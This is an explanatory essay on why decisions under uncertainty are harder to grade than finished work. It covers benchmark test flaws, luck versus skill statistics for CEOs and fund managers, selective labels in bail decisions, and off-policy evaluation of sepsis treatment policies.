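# Grading judgement: why decisions are harder to evaluate than finished work, and how advice can be tested

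## How finished work is tested, and what a decision lacks

Decision analysts, statisticians, physicians and, more recently, developers of AI systems all need to tell good advice from bad. Most methods for measuring the quality of work suit an *artefact*, which is a finished piece of work, such as code, a proof or a report, that a reviewer can check against a requirement. A *judgement* is a choice or recommendation made under uncertainty, where no fixed requirement settles which option is right. Examples include whether to operate on a patient or keep monitoring them, whether to settle a lawsuit or go to trial, and whether to launch a product this year.

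The difference matters in practice because people now take such advice from AI models. ChinaTalk's *AI Evals for the Situation Room, Explained* describes senior leaders across the world using these models for broad strategic decisions, while enormous effort goes into testing them on tasks like coding. Coding is a sensible place to begin because it shows what a good test looks like.

### How a test grades code

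A unit test is a short program that runs a piece of code on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. For example, a test of a function that should sort a list supplies 3, 1, 2 and passes only if the function returns 1, 2, 3.

SWE-bench, a set of programming tasks for comparing AI models, applies the same idea to real software. OpenAI describes the procedure in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). Each task starts from a reported problem that the developers of one of 12 open-source projects have already fixed. The model receives the report and the code as it stood before the fix, but not the tests. After the model changes the code, the benchmark runs tests that failed on the old code and should now pass, along with tests that passed on the old code and should still pass. The second group checks whether the change broke other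 functions. The model gets credit only if every test passes.

Much of the value of this arrangement comes from four properties. The requirement exists before the work starts. The check gives the same result on the same code no matter who runs it, at least when the machines are set up alike. Rerunning it takes little effort, so OpenAI could test one of its models on the same problems 64 times. The result comes quickly enough for a programmer to correct the work and try again.

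The tests can still be wrong. OpenAI selected the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified in 2024 to weed out bad tests, after three experts had reviewed each candidate. In February 2026 the company reported re-examining the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently. At least six engineers reviewed each one, and they found material faults in the tests or the problem description in 59.4% of the 138.

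The tests were too narrow in 35.5% of the audited tasks. One task was to make a diagram tool read Python's type hints, but its tests imported a function named `get_annotation`, which the description never mentioned, so a correct solution that used any other name failed. The tests were too wide in another 18.8%. The description of one mathematical bug covered a single issue, but the tests came from a fix for three, so models that correctly fixed the described issue failed on the other two. Another 5.1% of tasks had various other faults.

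OpenAI had picked these 138 tasks because a strong model had trouble solving them, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole set. It amounts to about 82 tasks, or 16% of the 500, even if every task outside the audit was sound. Some of the published solutions were also in models' training data, which can inflate scores. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests checked for a parameter that the description did not require, and the model's reasoning shows that it recalled the parameter from the software's later release. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended a successor, SWE-bench Pro. According to NeuronFeed's *OpenAI finds 30% of SWE-Bench Pro coding tasks contain evaluation flaws*, a later audit by the company found that faults broke about 30% of the successor's 731 public tasks.

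A test suite can therefore be wrong, and a high or low score on one deserves some suspicion. But the written description is a standard for the tests as well as the code, so the engineers could find the faults by comparing each test with the description, and anyone who doubts their findings can do the same. They can then rewrite a bad test and run every model again.

### Taking the properties away

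A program can check a sorting function's output against an expected result, but it cannot check a sales brochure this way, because many different brochures could be persuasive. An experienced marketer can still compare two brochures and prefer one, but this test is less repeatable, since a second marketer may prefer the other.

Experts can try to supply the missing standard by writing an *answer key*, a list of the responses that count as correct. Helzner (2026), in *Evaluating AI Decisions Under Uncertainty*, considers an insurer that must route each new claim to either ordinary handling or specialist review. Senior adjusters could label old claims with the right routing, and the insurer could count how often a system agrees with them. Helzner thinks this is useful, but he points out that a label may record only one reviewer's opinion or the local practice at the time. Labels based on how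 a claim later developed can be wrong for a different reason. A routine-looking claim may deteriorate in a way no one could have anticipated, and the label will then count a reasonable routing as an error.

Decisions also lack easy reruns. A marketer can revise a brochure and try it on new customers, but a government cannot invade a country as a trial. ChinaTalk argues that experiments to improve a model's coding are far easier and far less dangerous to run than an experiment on whether to invade or to sign a treaty.

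Decisions also often lack quick feedback. When the insurer routes a claim, the information that would show whether it chose well emerges over months or years. By then its workload and software may both have changed, so even a clear verdict could apply to a system no longer in use.

Few real decisions lack all four properties completely. A poker player has no answer key for a single hand but sees the result immediately and plays thousands more. Decisions like a product launch are hard to evaluate because the company makes the choice once and sees the result much later.

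### Launch now or wait a year

A firm asks an advisor whether to launch a new product now or wait a year. On the evidence available, the advisor puts the chance of success at 50% if the firm launches now and 70% if it spends another year on the product, and recommends waiting. The firm waits a year and launches, and the product fails.

The *decision* here is the choice to wait. The *outcome* is what happened afterwards, and the decision is only one of its causes. A recession or a rival's price cut could have made the product fail whatever the firm chose.

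To compare the options as they stood beforehand, an analyst can use *expected value*: the value of each possible result multiplied by its probability, added up over all the results. If success has probability *p*, then

expected value = *p* × (value of success) + (1 − *p*) × (value of failure).

If success is worth $10 million in either year and failure is worth nothing, launching now has an expected value of 0.5 × $10 million = $5 million, and waiting has an expected value of 0.7 × $10 million = $7 million. Waiting is better by $2 million on average, but a delayed launch will bring in either $10 million or nothing, with a 30% chance of nothing.

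*Decision quality* means how good a choice was given the information, options and aims the decision maker had at the time. The product's failure was not part of that information, so the recommendation to wait was still a good one if the advisor's two probabilities were sound.

This distinction between good decisions and good outcomes owes much to Ronald Howard, a Stanford professor whom former colleagues describe as a founder of decision analysis in Stanford MS&E's *Engineering good decisions*. In *Decision Analysis*, his own account of how the field began, Raiffa lists a 1966 paper by Howard as the first in print to refer to it. Howard urged his audiences not to confuse the quality of an outcome with the quality of the decision before it. Teachers of the subject now present this as elementary. The Decision Education Foundation's *Defining Decision Quality* gives the example of someone who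 applies for an attractive job and does not get it. Applying was not a mistake, and the same person would sensibly apply for the next one.

Some failures still come from bad advice rather than bad luck. The advisor may have had no basis for the 50% and 70% estimates. The calculation also assumed that success would be worth as much next year as this year. If a competitor's arrival would cut the value of a later success from $10 million to $7 million, waiting is worth 0.7 × $7 million = $4.9 million. Launching at once is worth $5 million, so the firm should have done that, even with the same probabilities. Waiting is the better choice only if a later success is worth more than about $7.14 million. The advisor may also have overlooked a third option, such as a trial in one city. A reviewer could investigate any of these possible faults without knowing how the product fared.

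Outcomes still matter. Better decisions lead to better outcomes on average, which is the only reason to care about making them. The National Academies' *Advancing the Art and Science of Decision-Making* (2026), a guide for transport officials and others, illustrates this with poker, where the correct play is the one with the highest probability of winning, even if that is only 51%. A player who sticks to such plays loses many hands but comes out ahead in the long run. The firm in the example has the outcome of only one decision, which is weak evidence of whether it decided well.

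### A good memo with an ungraded recommendation

The advisor presumably delivered the recommendation in a memo, which is an artefact. The firm can specify that the memo should cover market size and competitors, cite its sources, include a working spreadsheet and run to no more than five pages. A reviewer can check all of that in an afternoon. Suppose that a second, equally skilled advisor reads the same evidence and writes an equally clear and complete memo that recommends launching now. Both memos would pass the review. The firm would know that both authors were competent, but it still wouldn't know whether to launch now, which is what it was paying to find out.

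The most prominent attempt to grade professional work by AI systems, OpenAI's benchmark *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), shows both what grading finished work can do and its limits. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience turned their own work into 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. Each task consists of a request, often with reference files, and a deliverable. One example, reproduced in Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark*, is a one-page landscape stage plan for a touring band, with the front of the stage at the bottom and the loudspeakers numbered counterclockwise.

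For the 220 tasks that OpenAI made public, experts from the relevant occupation saw the request and ranked two or more unlabelled deliverables. Each comparison took over an hour on average. Two human graders agreed 71% of the time, so expert comparison was less repeatable than a unit test, but it still produced a usable measure of how often a model's deliverable was at least as good as a human professional's. The best model in the 2025 paper, Claude Opus 4.1, scored 47.6%. The team's *GDPval* poster for a 2026 conference puts the top model at roughly 74%, and in April 2026 OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* reported 84.9% for GPT-5.5, 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

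Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, runs the same tasks independently and converts blind comparisons into Elo ratings, the rating system used in chess. In November 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 led with a rating of 1866, plus or minus 26 points, but two other models were within ten points of it. The ratings measure models against one another, with one model fixed at 1600 as a reference point, so they are not comparable with OpenAI's percentages, which measure models against people.

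These gains are large and came quickly, but they measure the deliverable, including its appearance. In the 2025 results, Claude Opus 4.1 won 48% of comparisons on PowerPoint files but only 14% on plain text, where neat layout cannot help, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025). Formatting probably doesn't explain the whole difference, because Patwardhan and colleagues caution that the plain-text tasks tend to come from different occupations.

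The researchers also acknowledge what the benchmark omits. The prompts supply the full context, whereas at work a person often has to find out what the problem is. When the researchers cut the prompts to 42% of their length, removing hints about where to find data and how to approach the task, GPT-5 did worse. The benchmark also excludes tasks that depend on talking to other people. Nobody acts on the deliverables, so a mistake has no consequence beyond a lost comparison. Other experts who examined GPT-5's losing entries rated roughly 3% of them catastrophic, a category for things like a wrong diagnosis or advice to commit fraud, but the win rate counts these the same as losses over minor flaws.

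If the launch memo went through this procedure, an expert would compare it with a memo by a human advisor. She would notice a wrong total or a missing section, but she might also prefer the memo recommending a wait because she would have waited herself. Winning 85% of such comparisons would show that a model writes memos at least as well as professionals do. The benchmark does not test whether the professionals' own recommendations were any good.

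### Messy tasks and hard-to-verify tasks

GDPval's results suggest that AI systems have, in one sense, moved beyond the kind of task that a program can check. But the online essay *“Messy” tasks vs. hard-to-verify tasks* distinguishes tasks whose success can't be reduced to a rule from tasks whose success is hard to observe. It describes language models giving comments that its author found helpful on a complex philosophical draft, and argues that this doesn't show they can do well where success is hard to verify. Nobody could write down a rule for what makes a suggestion seem reasonable to a writer, but it is easy to ask the writer whether it does. Hardly anyone checks whether the suggestion leaves eventual readers with better-informed views. The two probably go together to some extent, but the comments would look just as impressive if the correlation were weak.

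The launch decision is the opposite. Its goal is clear, since the firm could write it down as a sales figure and a date, but the firm cannot readily verify that waiting was right. Success at messy tasks such as GDPval's is therefore weak evidence of success at giving advice.

Some hard-to-verify tasks can be graded later, once their results are known. If the memo predicts that a rival will enter the market by June, or that production costs will fall by a tenth, the firm can check those predictions a year later. An AI developer could similarly ask users after six weeks what had worked. For other tasks, waiting does not help, because no later event settles the question. Specialists may dispute the merits of a research programme for years, and the firm that held its product back for a year will never see how the product would have sold in that time.

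## How little one outcome says about the decision behind it

The product's failure gives the firm that waited a year one piece of evidence about the advice. To decide how far this should lower its opinion of the advisor, the firm needs some idea of how much such results depend on the decision rather than on everything else.

### Value plus luck

A simple model separates the two:

outcome = expected value of the decision + luck.

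Luck here means the difference between the result and the value expected beforehand. It averages zero, because any predictable part of it would already be included in the expected value. If waiting had an expected value of $7 million, the failure, which was worth nothing, involved $7 million of bad luck, while a success worth $10 million would have involved $3 million of good luck.

Over many decisions, the variance of the outcomes (their average squared distance from the mean) is the variance of the expected values plus the variance of the luck. *Reliability* is the share that comes from differences between the decisions:

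reliability = variance of expected values / (variance of expected values + variance of luck).

At a reliability of 1, outcomes rank decisions perfectly. At 0 they carry no information about them.

Suppose that half of all launches have a 70% chance of success and half have a 50% chance, with a success again worth $10 million. The expected values are $7 million and $5 million. Each is $1 million from the mean of $6 million, so their variance is 1, measured in squared millions. The variance due to luck is 100 × *p* × (1 − *p*), which is 21 for the better launches and 25 for the worse ones, or 23 on average. Reliability is therefore 1/24, which means that differences in decisions account for only about 4% of the variation in results, even though a better decision adds $2 million on average.

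### What one success or failure is worth

The firm does not know whether the advisor's plan really had a 70% chance or only a 50% chance. If it starts by considering these equally likely, Bayes' rule gives the probability that it should hold after a success:

(0.5 × 0.7) / (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.35 / 0.60 ≈ 58%.

After a failure, the same calculation uses the chances of failing:

(0.5 × 0.3) / (0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.15 / 0.40 ≈ 38%.

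So the failure should make the firm somewhat more doubtful of the advice. The result was $6 million below average, and the firm's estimate of the plan's worth should fall by that shortfall multiplied by the reliability, 1/24, which takes it from $6 million to $5.75 million. People tend to react to a single result far more strongly than this.

One outcome can be informative if good and bad plans have very different chances of success. If a plan is equally likely to be a good one with a 95% chance of success or a bad one with a 5% chance, a single success raises the probability that it was the good one from 50% to 95%. But firms seldom pay for advice on choices where the difference is that large.

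### How many decisions it takes

More outcomes help because averaging *n* independent results divides the variance of luck by *n*. In the launch example, the average of 23 results has a reliability of 50%. We can also apply Bayes' rule to a whole record. Each success multiplies the odds that the advisor is the 70% kind rather than the 50% kind by 0.7/0.5 = 1.4, and each failure multiplies them by 0.3/0.5 = 0.6. From even odds, nine successes in a row bring the probability to 95%, but even a 70% advisor has only a 4% chance of such a run. With a more typical seven successes in every ten, reaching 95% takes about 36 decisions.

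Often the firm wants to compare two advisors. Say that one advisor's recommendations succeed 70% of the time and another's 50%, and that each has made *n* of them. The gap between their observed success rates will vary around the true gap of 20 points, with a standard error of

√[(0.7 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.5) / *n*].

By convention, a gap is statistically significant at the 5% level if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors in either direction, which would happen in only 5% of comparisons between two equally good advisors. For the test to have 80% *power*, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real gap, the true gap has to lie another 0.84 standard errors beyond that threshold, or 2.80 in all. Setting the true gap *d* equal to 2.80 standard errors and solving for *n* gives

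*n* = 2.80² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / *d*².

For success rates of 70% and 50%, this comes to about 90 decisions by each advisor. With only ten decisions each, the 50% advisor would match or beat the 70% advisor about 24% of the time. For success rates of 55% and 50%, the number needed rises to about 1,560 each, because the formula divides by the square of the gap. A five-point gap still matters, since on $10 million launches it is worth $500,000 per launch.

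These figures assume that the luck in one decision is independent of the luck in the next. A recession, however, hurts all of an advisor's projects at once. If the outcomes of any two decisions have a correlation of *ρ*, then *n* decisions tell the firm as much about an advisor's average as

effective number = *n* / [1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*]

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.1, 90 decisions are worth about nine, and no number of decisions is ever worth more than ten. Even a correlation of 0.01 means that the firm needs about 890 decisions to get the value of 90.

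Comparing advisors who worked in the same market in the same years reduces the problem, because shocks that affect them equally cancel out. The comparison is still distorted by shocks that favour one advisor's habits. Someone who always recommends expansion, for example, will look good for as long as a boom lasts, however many expansions the record contains. An AI model that advised thousands of firms would quickly pass 1,560 decisions, but if it gave them all similar advice in the same economy, its record might provide only as much evidence as a small fraction of that many independent decisions.

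Few people who make strategic decisions come near these totals. A chief executive who makes three major decisions a year would need 30 years to reach 90 and 520 years to reach 1,560. Those decisions would also differ so much that their average would be hard to interpret.

### The dispute over chief executives

Since the 1970s, management researchers have tried to estimate the "CEO effect", the share of the variation in company performance that goes with who is running the company. They usually measure performance by return on assets. Using a statistical model, they attribute as much of the variation as they can to the calendar year, then the industry, then the company, and finally the CEO. Most estimates are near 15%.

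Fitza (2014), in *The Use of Variance Decomposition in the Investigation of CEO Effects*, tested this method on data in which CEOs could have no effect. On real returns, the method attributed 17.7% of the variation to CEOs. He then replaced every return with a random number from a distribution with the same mean and spread, keeping the companies, industries and CEO tenures unchanged. Across 100 trials, the method attributed an average of 13.3% of the variation in these random numbers to CEOs. Allowing for a margin of error, Fitza concluded that only 3.9 percentage points of the original 17.7% were distinguishable from chance.

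The random data produce a CEO effect because a short run of random numbers rarely averages out to the overall mean. Quigley and Graffin (2017), in *Reaffirming the CEO Effect Is Significant and Much Larger Than Chance*, rebuilt the data set with 20,348 company-years, 1,399 companies and 3,627 CEOs, which gives each CEO fewer than six annual results on average. A model with an average for every CEO fits 2,228 more averages than a model with one per company. In pure noise, each extra average accounts for about 1/20,348 of the variation, so together they should account for about 11%, and Quigley and Graffin measured 11.0%.

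They then showed that standard corrections remove this distortion. Adjusted R-squared, a measure of fit that penalises a model for each extra average, gave a CEO effect of 13.0% in the real data and zero in the random data. A multilevel model, which groups CEOs within companies and companies within industries, gave 21.8% in the real data and 0.1% in the random data. Fitza's random numbers therefore do not show that the real CEO effect is mostly noise.

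Neither correction removes luck that lasts for a CEO's whole tenure, as Quigley and Graffin acknowledge. Mary Barra inherited a recall of faulty ignition switches at General Motors, and another CEO might inherit a successful product. Quigley and Graffin expect such luck to cancel out over many CEOs, since it hides some distinctive performances and exaggerates others. It would cancel out in an average, but the CEO effect is a variance. If tenure-long luck is independent of ability, its variance adds to that of ability, and the estimate is too high however large the sample is.

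Taken at face value, the multilevel estimates imply that company results over an average CEO tenure of 5.6 years measure the CEO's contribution with a reliability of about 70%, because good and bad years largely average out. But averaging does not remove luck that lasts for the whole tenure.

Fitza (2017) replied in *How much do CEOs really matter?* that under more realistic assumptions about how chance affects companies, the CEO effect is almost indistinguishable from luck, regardless of method. Rönkkö, Maheshwaree and Schmidt (2023) disagreed with both Fitza's conclusion and recent claims of a much larger effect. In *The CEO effect and performance variation over time*, they used a multilevel model that allows for good or bad performance carrying over from one year to the next.

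Shimao, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the CEO Effect Through a Machine Learning Lens*, tested whether information about the CEO helps to predict results that a model has not yet seen. They tried close to 100 models on 20 years of data from 1,245 firms and 1,779 CEOs, and found no substantive improvement over predictions from information about the firm alone. Koren, Orban and colleagues (2025), in *CEOs and Firm Performance*, used records of all Hungarian firms from 1992 to 2022 to compare real changes of CEO with fake ones, which they assigned at random to firms whose leadership had stayed the same. Any apparent CEO effect before and after a fake change must come from something else, so the fake changes provide a baseline. They found that a CEO better than the incumbent raised firm performance by 3% and a worse one lowered it by 2%.

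CEOs probably make some difference, but researchers with twenty or thirty years of data on thousands of companies still disagree about how much. A board judging one CEO has only five or six annual results. The CEO effect is also broader than decision quality, since it would include a talent for hiring or motivating staff.

### The evidence from fund managers

Fund managers should be easier to judge because they make many decisions, the market prices the results every day, and an investor can compare each fund with a passive portfolio that took similar risks. The fund's *alpha* is the average amount by which its return exceeds that portfolio's.

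Fama and French (2010), in *Luck versus Skill in the Cross-Section of Mutual Fund Returns*, examined 3,156 actively managed US share funds between January 1984 and September 2006. To find out what luck alone could produce, they subtracted each fund's estimated alpha from its returns, so that every fund's true alpha was zero. In each of 10,000 simulations, they drew 273 months at random from the period, allowing repeats, and estimated every fund's alpha again from those months. Using the same months for all the funds preserved their tendency to do well or badly together.

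The economist John Cochrane explains the logic in his notes on the paper. If a fund's returns vary over time with a standard deviation of σ, luck alone should make funds' average returns over *T* periods differ with a standard deviation of only σ/√*T*. A wider spread means that some funds have skill.

After costs, about 30% of the funds had a positive estimated alpha. Funds around the 90th percentile had beaten their benchmarks by more than 3.3% a year over their time in the sample. Fama and French compared these results with simulations in which every manager had just enough skill to cover costs. When they adjusted for the precision of each estimate, the simulated funds at that rank did better than the real ones in about 90% of the simulations. They concluded that most of the funds with positive alphas were "just lucky".

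Before expenses, more funds had very good or very bad records than luck would usually produce, so some managers had skill and others had negative skill. Fama and French estimated that true alphas varied between funds with a standard deviation of about 1.25% a year, while the standard error of one fund's estimated alpha averaged 3.4%. Putting both into the reliability formula gives 1.25² / (1.25² + 3.4²), or about 12%, so a fund that had beaten its benchmark by 5% a year before expenses would have an expected true alpha of only about 0.6%.

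The average fund in the sample had a record of just over nine years. By rough extrapolation from that, it would take several hundred years of returns to have an 80% chance of detecting a true alpha of 1.25%, which is higher than about five-sixths of managers achieve.

The finding that so few managers can cover their costs may be too harsh. Harvey and Liu (2022), in *Luck versus Skill in the Cross Section of Mutual Fund Returns*, showed that the method has trouble detecting skilled funds. Its simulations draw months at random, which can leave a young fund with only a few returns. Such a fund can look extraordinary by chance, so the simulated results set the bar for real funds too high. After correcting for this, Harvey and Liu obtained results between those of Fama and French and those of an earlier, more favourable study.

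British funds did no better. Blake, Caulfield and colleagues (2017) applied the earlier study's method to UK managers and found that 95% failed to outperform luck even before fees, and that all of them failed under Fama and French's method.

### Why the best record may not belong to the best advisor

A firm usually chooses an advisor by looking at many records and picking an outstanding one. Among 1,000 advisors whose plans succeed half the time, about two will have nine successes in a row by chance. Earlier, nine successes in a row raised the probability that an advisor's plans succeed 70% of the time to 95%, but that calculation started from even odds. If only one advisor in twenty is that good, the same record raises the probability to just 52%.

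Even so, a better record in this example always points to a better advisor. In *Top performers are not the most impressive when extreme performance indicates unreliability*, Denrell and Liu (2012) showed that in other cases the people with the very best results may have lower expected ability than those whose results are somewhat worse. Whether this happens depends, they say, on whether skill alone could have produced the extreme result or luck was also needed.

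A larger profit can be weaker evidence of an advisor's skill, as an invented example shows. Half of all advisors are skilled and add $1 million to a client's profit on average, while the rest reduce it by $1 million on average. Half of each group work in steady markets, where luck has a standard deviation of $1 million, and half work in volatile markets, where it is $10 million. The client sees only the result. An advisor who made $2 million probably works in a steady market, where unskilled advisors rarely do so well, so the chance that this advisor is skilled is about 87%. An advisor who made $15 million almost certainly works in a volatile market, where skill hardly affects the result, so the chance is only about 57%. A client who knew which market each advisor worked in could correct for this, but with strategic decisions it is often unclear how much luck was involved.

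Selecting more strictly on performance can leave a less skilled group. In *When More Selection is Worse*, Denrell, Liu and Le Mens (2017) modelled performance as skill plus noise and repeatedly removed the poor performers. The average skill of the survivors could rise at first and later fall, even though skill was unrelated to risk-taking. This can happen when the noise has a long tail, meaning that it occasionally produces enormous values, because an extreme result is then weak evidence of skill.

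The same problem affects people who become famous for one bold prediction. Denrell and Fang (2010), in *Predicting the Next Big Thing*, showed that correctly predicting an extreme event, such as a huge hit, can be a sign of poor forecasting ability. Someone who regularly makes extreme predictions is usually wrong, but is more likely than a careful forecaster to have predicted the rare event that people remember.

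### When outcomes are enough

Some decisions do come in large numbers with quick results. A bakery chain with 50 shops decides every evening how many loaves each shop should bake. If it gave half the shops to one planner and half to another, it could have over 1,500 results from each within about two months. The decisions are all of the same kind, and the chain knows by closing time how much bread was left over. A hot day would affect many shops at once, but it would affect both planners' shops. If one planner's shops made more money, the chain would have good reason to prefer that planner without examining the reasoning.

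Judging decisions by their outcomes requires more than a large number of decisions. Helzner (2026), in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, argues that treating outcomes as a direct measure of decision quality requires strong assumptions, such as that the decision maker has suitable incentives and enough information to learn the true probabilities. A planner who sees sales figures every day can learn how likely a shop is to run out of stock, but an advisor on a first launch in a new market has no such record to learn from.

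The cases must also be comparable. If the chain gave one planner all the shops near railway stations, where demand hardly changes, that planner would waste less bread even without making better decisions. More results would only make it look more certain, wrongly, that the planner had better judgement.

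## What would have happened otherwise

The bakery chain can compare its two planners because it sees results from both. The firm that waited a year to launch its product sees only the result of waiting, since it could not also launch immediately. Even if luck played no part in business, the firm would still not know how an immediate launch would have turned out.

### Two results, one of them missing

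Statisticians describe this problem with *potential outcomes*, the results that each option would produce if the decision maker chose it. Write *Y*(wait) for what the firm earns if it waits and *Y*(now) for what it earns if it launches at once. Then

effect of waiting = *Y*(wait) − *Y*(now).

Jerzy Neyman introduced this way of thinking for experiments in 1923, and Donald Rubin extended it to non-experimental data in 1974. The firm can observe only one of the two terms, a limitation that Paul Holland named the fundamental problem of causal inference in 1986. The missing term is the *counterfactual*, what would have happened if the firm had taken the other option.

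In the example, *Y*(wait) turned out to be zero. Waiting cost the firm $10 million if an immediate launch would have succeeded, and nothing if it would have failed too. The firm can't tell which, even if the advisor was exactly right that the chance of success was 70% after waiting and 50% with an immediate launch. Those figures fit at least two possibilities. Perhaps any product that would sell now would also sell next year, and the extra work rescues some others, in which case this product would have failed either way. Or perhaps delayed launches fail only when a rival arrives during the year, and every product that fails this way, including this one, would have sold well if launched immediately.

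The average effect of a choice is easier to estimate than its effect in a single case. If one group of firms waits and a similar group launches at once, the difference between their average results is an estimate of the average effect of waiting. Assigning the options by chance would make the groups similar, but most records come from people who had reasons for their choices, so the groups may have differed from the start.

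### The defendants whom judges detain

If a judge releases a defendant before trial, the court finds out whether that person returns for the hearing. If the judge detains the defendant, nobody finds out whether that person would have returned. Data like these have *selective labels*, meaning they record the result only for the option that someone chose.

Suppose that judges release 700 of 1,000 defendants and 70 of those miss their court date. If the judges had released everyone, between 70 and 370 defendants (7% to 37%) could have missed their dates. An algorithm that would release some of the 300 detained defendants may make better decisions than the judges or more reckless ones, and the court's records cannot show which.

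An analyst who assumes that detained defendants would behave like released ones with similar files may be wrong, because judges also act on information that the files leave out, as *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) points out. Some defendants are not eligible for bail, and *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) argues that the usual corrections fail for them because no similar defendants were released. It proposes relying on the experts' knowledge instead, for instance by treating a case as high-risk if they consistently agree that it is. That would also preserve any mistake the experts share. According to *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (2026), every method of filling in the missing results depends on assumptions that nobody can verify.

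*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg et al., 2018) gets around part of the problem by comparing lenient and strict judges. Courts often assign cases more or less at random, so both kinds of judge see similar defendants. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants and a strict judge releases 80. An algorithm can pick out the ten it rates as riskiest among the lenient judge's 90. Detaining those ten would leave 80 people free, as many as the strict judge releases, and the court already knows how all 80 behaved because the lenient judge released them. If 12 of the 90 missed their court date, including five of the ten, then seven of the remaining 80 missed theirs. If nine of the strict judge's 80 missed theirs, the algorithm chose whom else to detain better than the strict judge did.

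Kleinberg and colleagues concluded that an algorithm could reduce crime without detaining more people. Their comparison can test the effect of detaining people whom a lenient judge released, but not of releasing people whom every judge detained. It also includes only the results that the analyst chose to measure, and a judge may have released someone for another reason, such as keeping a family together.

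Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, found the same gap in Dane County, Wisconsin, where judges saw an algorithm's bail recommendations in a random selection of hearings. In 943 hearings where the judge did not see the recommendation, the judge's decision differed from it 284 times. In 195 of these cases the judge released someone without a deposit when the algorithm recommended cash bail, so the researchers could see what followed. In the other 89 the judge required cash bail when the algorithm did not recommend it, so the researchers could not see what would have followed a release without a deposit.

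Ben-Michael and colleagues calculated the best and worst performance that the data allowed, instead of guessing at the missing results. The range was narrow enough to show that the algorithm alone would have made more errors than the judges in predicting missed court dates and violent crime. This need not contradict Kleinberg and colleagues, because the Dane County algorithm is a simple formula that uses age and criminal history.

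### Reweighting old decisions

When records contain many decisions of the same kind, analysts can use them to estimate how a new decision rule, or *policy*, would have done, without trying it. This is called *off-policy evaluation* because the records were made under a different policy.

For each past case *i*, the analyst needs to know the circumstances *x*ᵢ, the action *a*ᵢ and the result *r*ᵢ. In the notation of *Optimal and Adaptive Off-policy Evaluation in Contextual Bandits* (2016), μ(*a* | *x*) is the probability with which the old policy took action *a* in circumstances *x*, and π(*a* | *x*) is the probability with which the new one would. Each case gets the weight

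*w*ᵢ = π(*a*ᵢ | *x*ᵢ) / μ(*a*ᵢ | *x*ᵢ),

and the *inverse-probability-weighted* estimate for *n* cases is

value of the new policy = (1/*n*) Σ *w*ᵢ*r*ᵢ.

If the old policy took an action only a tenth of the time and the new policy would always take it, each recorded instance of that action gets a weight of 10, because it represents itself and nine similar cases in which the old policy did something else.

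For example, the insurer that routes claims to ordinary handling or specialist review might once have assigned them at random, with each claim having a 10% chance of specialist review. It now wants to send all injury claims to specialists and all other claims to ordinary handling. Ten of the 20 claims on record involved injuries. One of those went to a specialist, and nine of the non-injury claims went to ordinary handling. These ten claims were handled as the proposed rule would have required, and the remaining ten get a weight of zero because they were not.

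Each of the nine ordinary claims has a weight of 1/0.9 = 10/9, and the specialist claim has a weight of 1/0.1 = 10. If the insurer settled six of the nine within a year, and the specialist claim too, the new rule's estimated settlement rate is

(6 × 10/9 + 1 × 10) / 20 ≈ 83%.

Had the specialist claim dragged on, the estimate would have been 33%. The *effective sample size* measures this dependence on a few cases:

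effective sample size = (Σ *w*ᵢ)² / Σ *w*ᵢ² = 20² / [9 × (10/9)² + 10²] = 3.6.

The ten usable claims are therefore worth about as much as 3.6 claims with equal weights.

A *doubly robust* estimate reduces the reliance on heavily weighted cases by adding a model that predicts the result of each action. If *r̂*(*x*ᵢ, *a*ᵢ) is the prediction for the action taken and *r̂*(*x*ᵢ, π) is the prediction for what the new policy would do, then

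value of the new policy = (1/*n*) Σ {*r̂*(*x*ᵢ, π) + *w*ᵢ[*r*ᵢ − *r̂*(*x*ᵢ, *a*ᵢ)]}.

The weights now apply only to the model's errors. Suppose the insurer's model predicts a 70% settlement rate for the non-injury claims under ordinary handling and an average of 60% for the injury claims under specialists, which makes 65% overall. The one claim that went to a specialist was easy, and the model's predicted chance of settlement was 90%. Its success was only 10 percentage points better than predicted, so after weighting it adds 5 points to the 65%. The ordinary claims did slightly worse than predicted and take off nearly 2 points. The estimate is now 68% rather than 83%.

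According to *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning* (2011), such an estimate is unbiased if either the probabilities or the predictions are accurate. The insurer knows its probabilities because it drew lots, but an analyst who has to estimate the probabilities as well as the predictions could get both wrong.

### The AI Clinician

The best-known dispute over these methods concerns sepsis, a reaction to infection that damages the organs. Doctors treating it must repeatedly decide how much to give of intravenous fluid and of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. In *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018) used hospital records to search for a better dosing policy. They sorted patients' conditions into 750 states and doses into 25 combinations, with a new decision every four hours. They assigned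 100 points for a patient's survival and minus 100 for a death.

The team built 500 versions of the system and tested the best one on 79,073 intensive care admissions at 128 hospitals. They used *weighted importance sampling*, which reweights cases as above but divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of cases. They estimated a median value of 84.5 for the AI policy and 56.9 for the doctors' actual treatment. Mortality was lowest among patients whose doses matched the AI's recommendations.

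Five months earlier, *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2018) had shown how such results can mislead. Three researchers, including Komorowski, worked on both papers, and the set-ups were similar. One obstacle was that a patient's outcome follows a series of decisions. The weight for the series is the product of the weights for each decision, so one departure from a fixed policy makes it zero. Of 3,855 test patients, an average of only 25 had received exactly what the learned policy recommended throughout. (Gottesman and colleagues call this count the effective sample size. The formula above gives the same number or a lower one.) These patients' stays were also unusually short, averaging 3.7 four-hour periods, compared with 13 for all patients.

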